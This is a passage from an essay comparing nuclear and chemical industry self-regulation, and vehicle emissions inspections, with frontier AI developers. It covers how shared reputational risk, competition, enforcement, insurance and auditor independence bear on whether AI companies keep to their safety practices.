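| **Effect of one member's accident on the others** | It damages their reputation. | It could close all their plants. | Uncertain |

Nuclear operators had a strong motive to care about one another's safety because an accident at one plant could hurt them all. After Three Mile Island, a utility executive told his peers that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee", because the public could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity. The blogger Devanney points out that the industry's liability law also made operators, in effect, one another's insurers. Chemical companies shared a reputation commons, in which one company's conduct affected how people saw the others. King and Lenox note that a trade association can protect a shared reputation by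 changing what people think instead of what companies do.

But motive alone would not have stopped an operator from cutting corners and relying on the others to be careful. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from informed outsiders. They add that antitrust law often limits how far competitors can punish one another. Responsible Care later made compliance and auditing mandatory, according to a trade press article by Basta. Comparing members' emissions before and after that change would be a good test of King and Lenox's explanation.

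INPO also had an easier task than an AI equivalent would. A regulated utility could usually recover the cost of safety work through its prices, and it did not lose customers to a less careful utility in another state. Many plants now sell power in competitive markets instead. Taylor and Wolak worry that this could tempt owners to keep an unsafe plant running when prices soar. A plant with running costs of $15 per megawatt-hour earns about $40 per megawatt-hour at typical prices, but it could have earned almost $3,000 at the peak of the Texas market in 2011. INPO's index of safety and performance nearly doubled between 1995 and 2004, as these markets spread, so competition did not obviously make the plants less safe. However, the index also rises with output, which competition encourages.

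### What decides whether competition harms safety

Competition can improve safety when buyers notice how safe a product is and choose accordingly. AI customers notice when a product is unreliable, but not when its developer skipped a test for rare dangers. Customers who dislike refusals may even prefer a laxer developer, much as drivers prefer garages that inspect their cars leniently. Publishing test results may not be enough to change this. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for every structure, yet scientists still rushed because their careers depended more on being first than on quality.

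A company's incentives also depend on who suffers when something goes wrong. A garage loses almost nothing when it passes a car that should fail its emissions test, while a nuclear operator could lose its whole business because of another company's accident. AI developers are somewhere in between, depending on whether the public would blame an accident on one company or on AI in general. Taylor and Wolak argue that banks have less reason than nuclear operators to police one another, because people regard finance as essential and won't shut it down after a crisis. If the economy comes to depend on AI in the same way, developers will have less to fear from one another's accidents.

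Frontier AI is weakest on enforcement, which is also where companies and governments could change the most. INPO's inspectors had the backing of an insurer and a federal agency. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI can report what they find, but neither they nor the accord's auditors can penalise a developer. If an insurer refused to cover developers without an independent inspection, the inspectors would gain some of INPO's power, provided developers needed the insurance.

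The new audits will be an early test of how far the emissions study applies to AI. If AI auditors behave like the garages, developers will tend to replace auditors that report serious problems, and new audit firms will become more lenient as more competitors enter the market. Researchers could check both predictions if developers disclosed who audits them, when they change auditors and what each auditor concluded.
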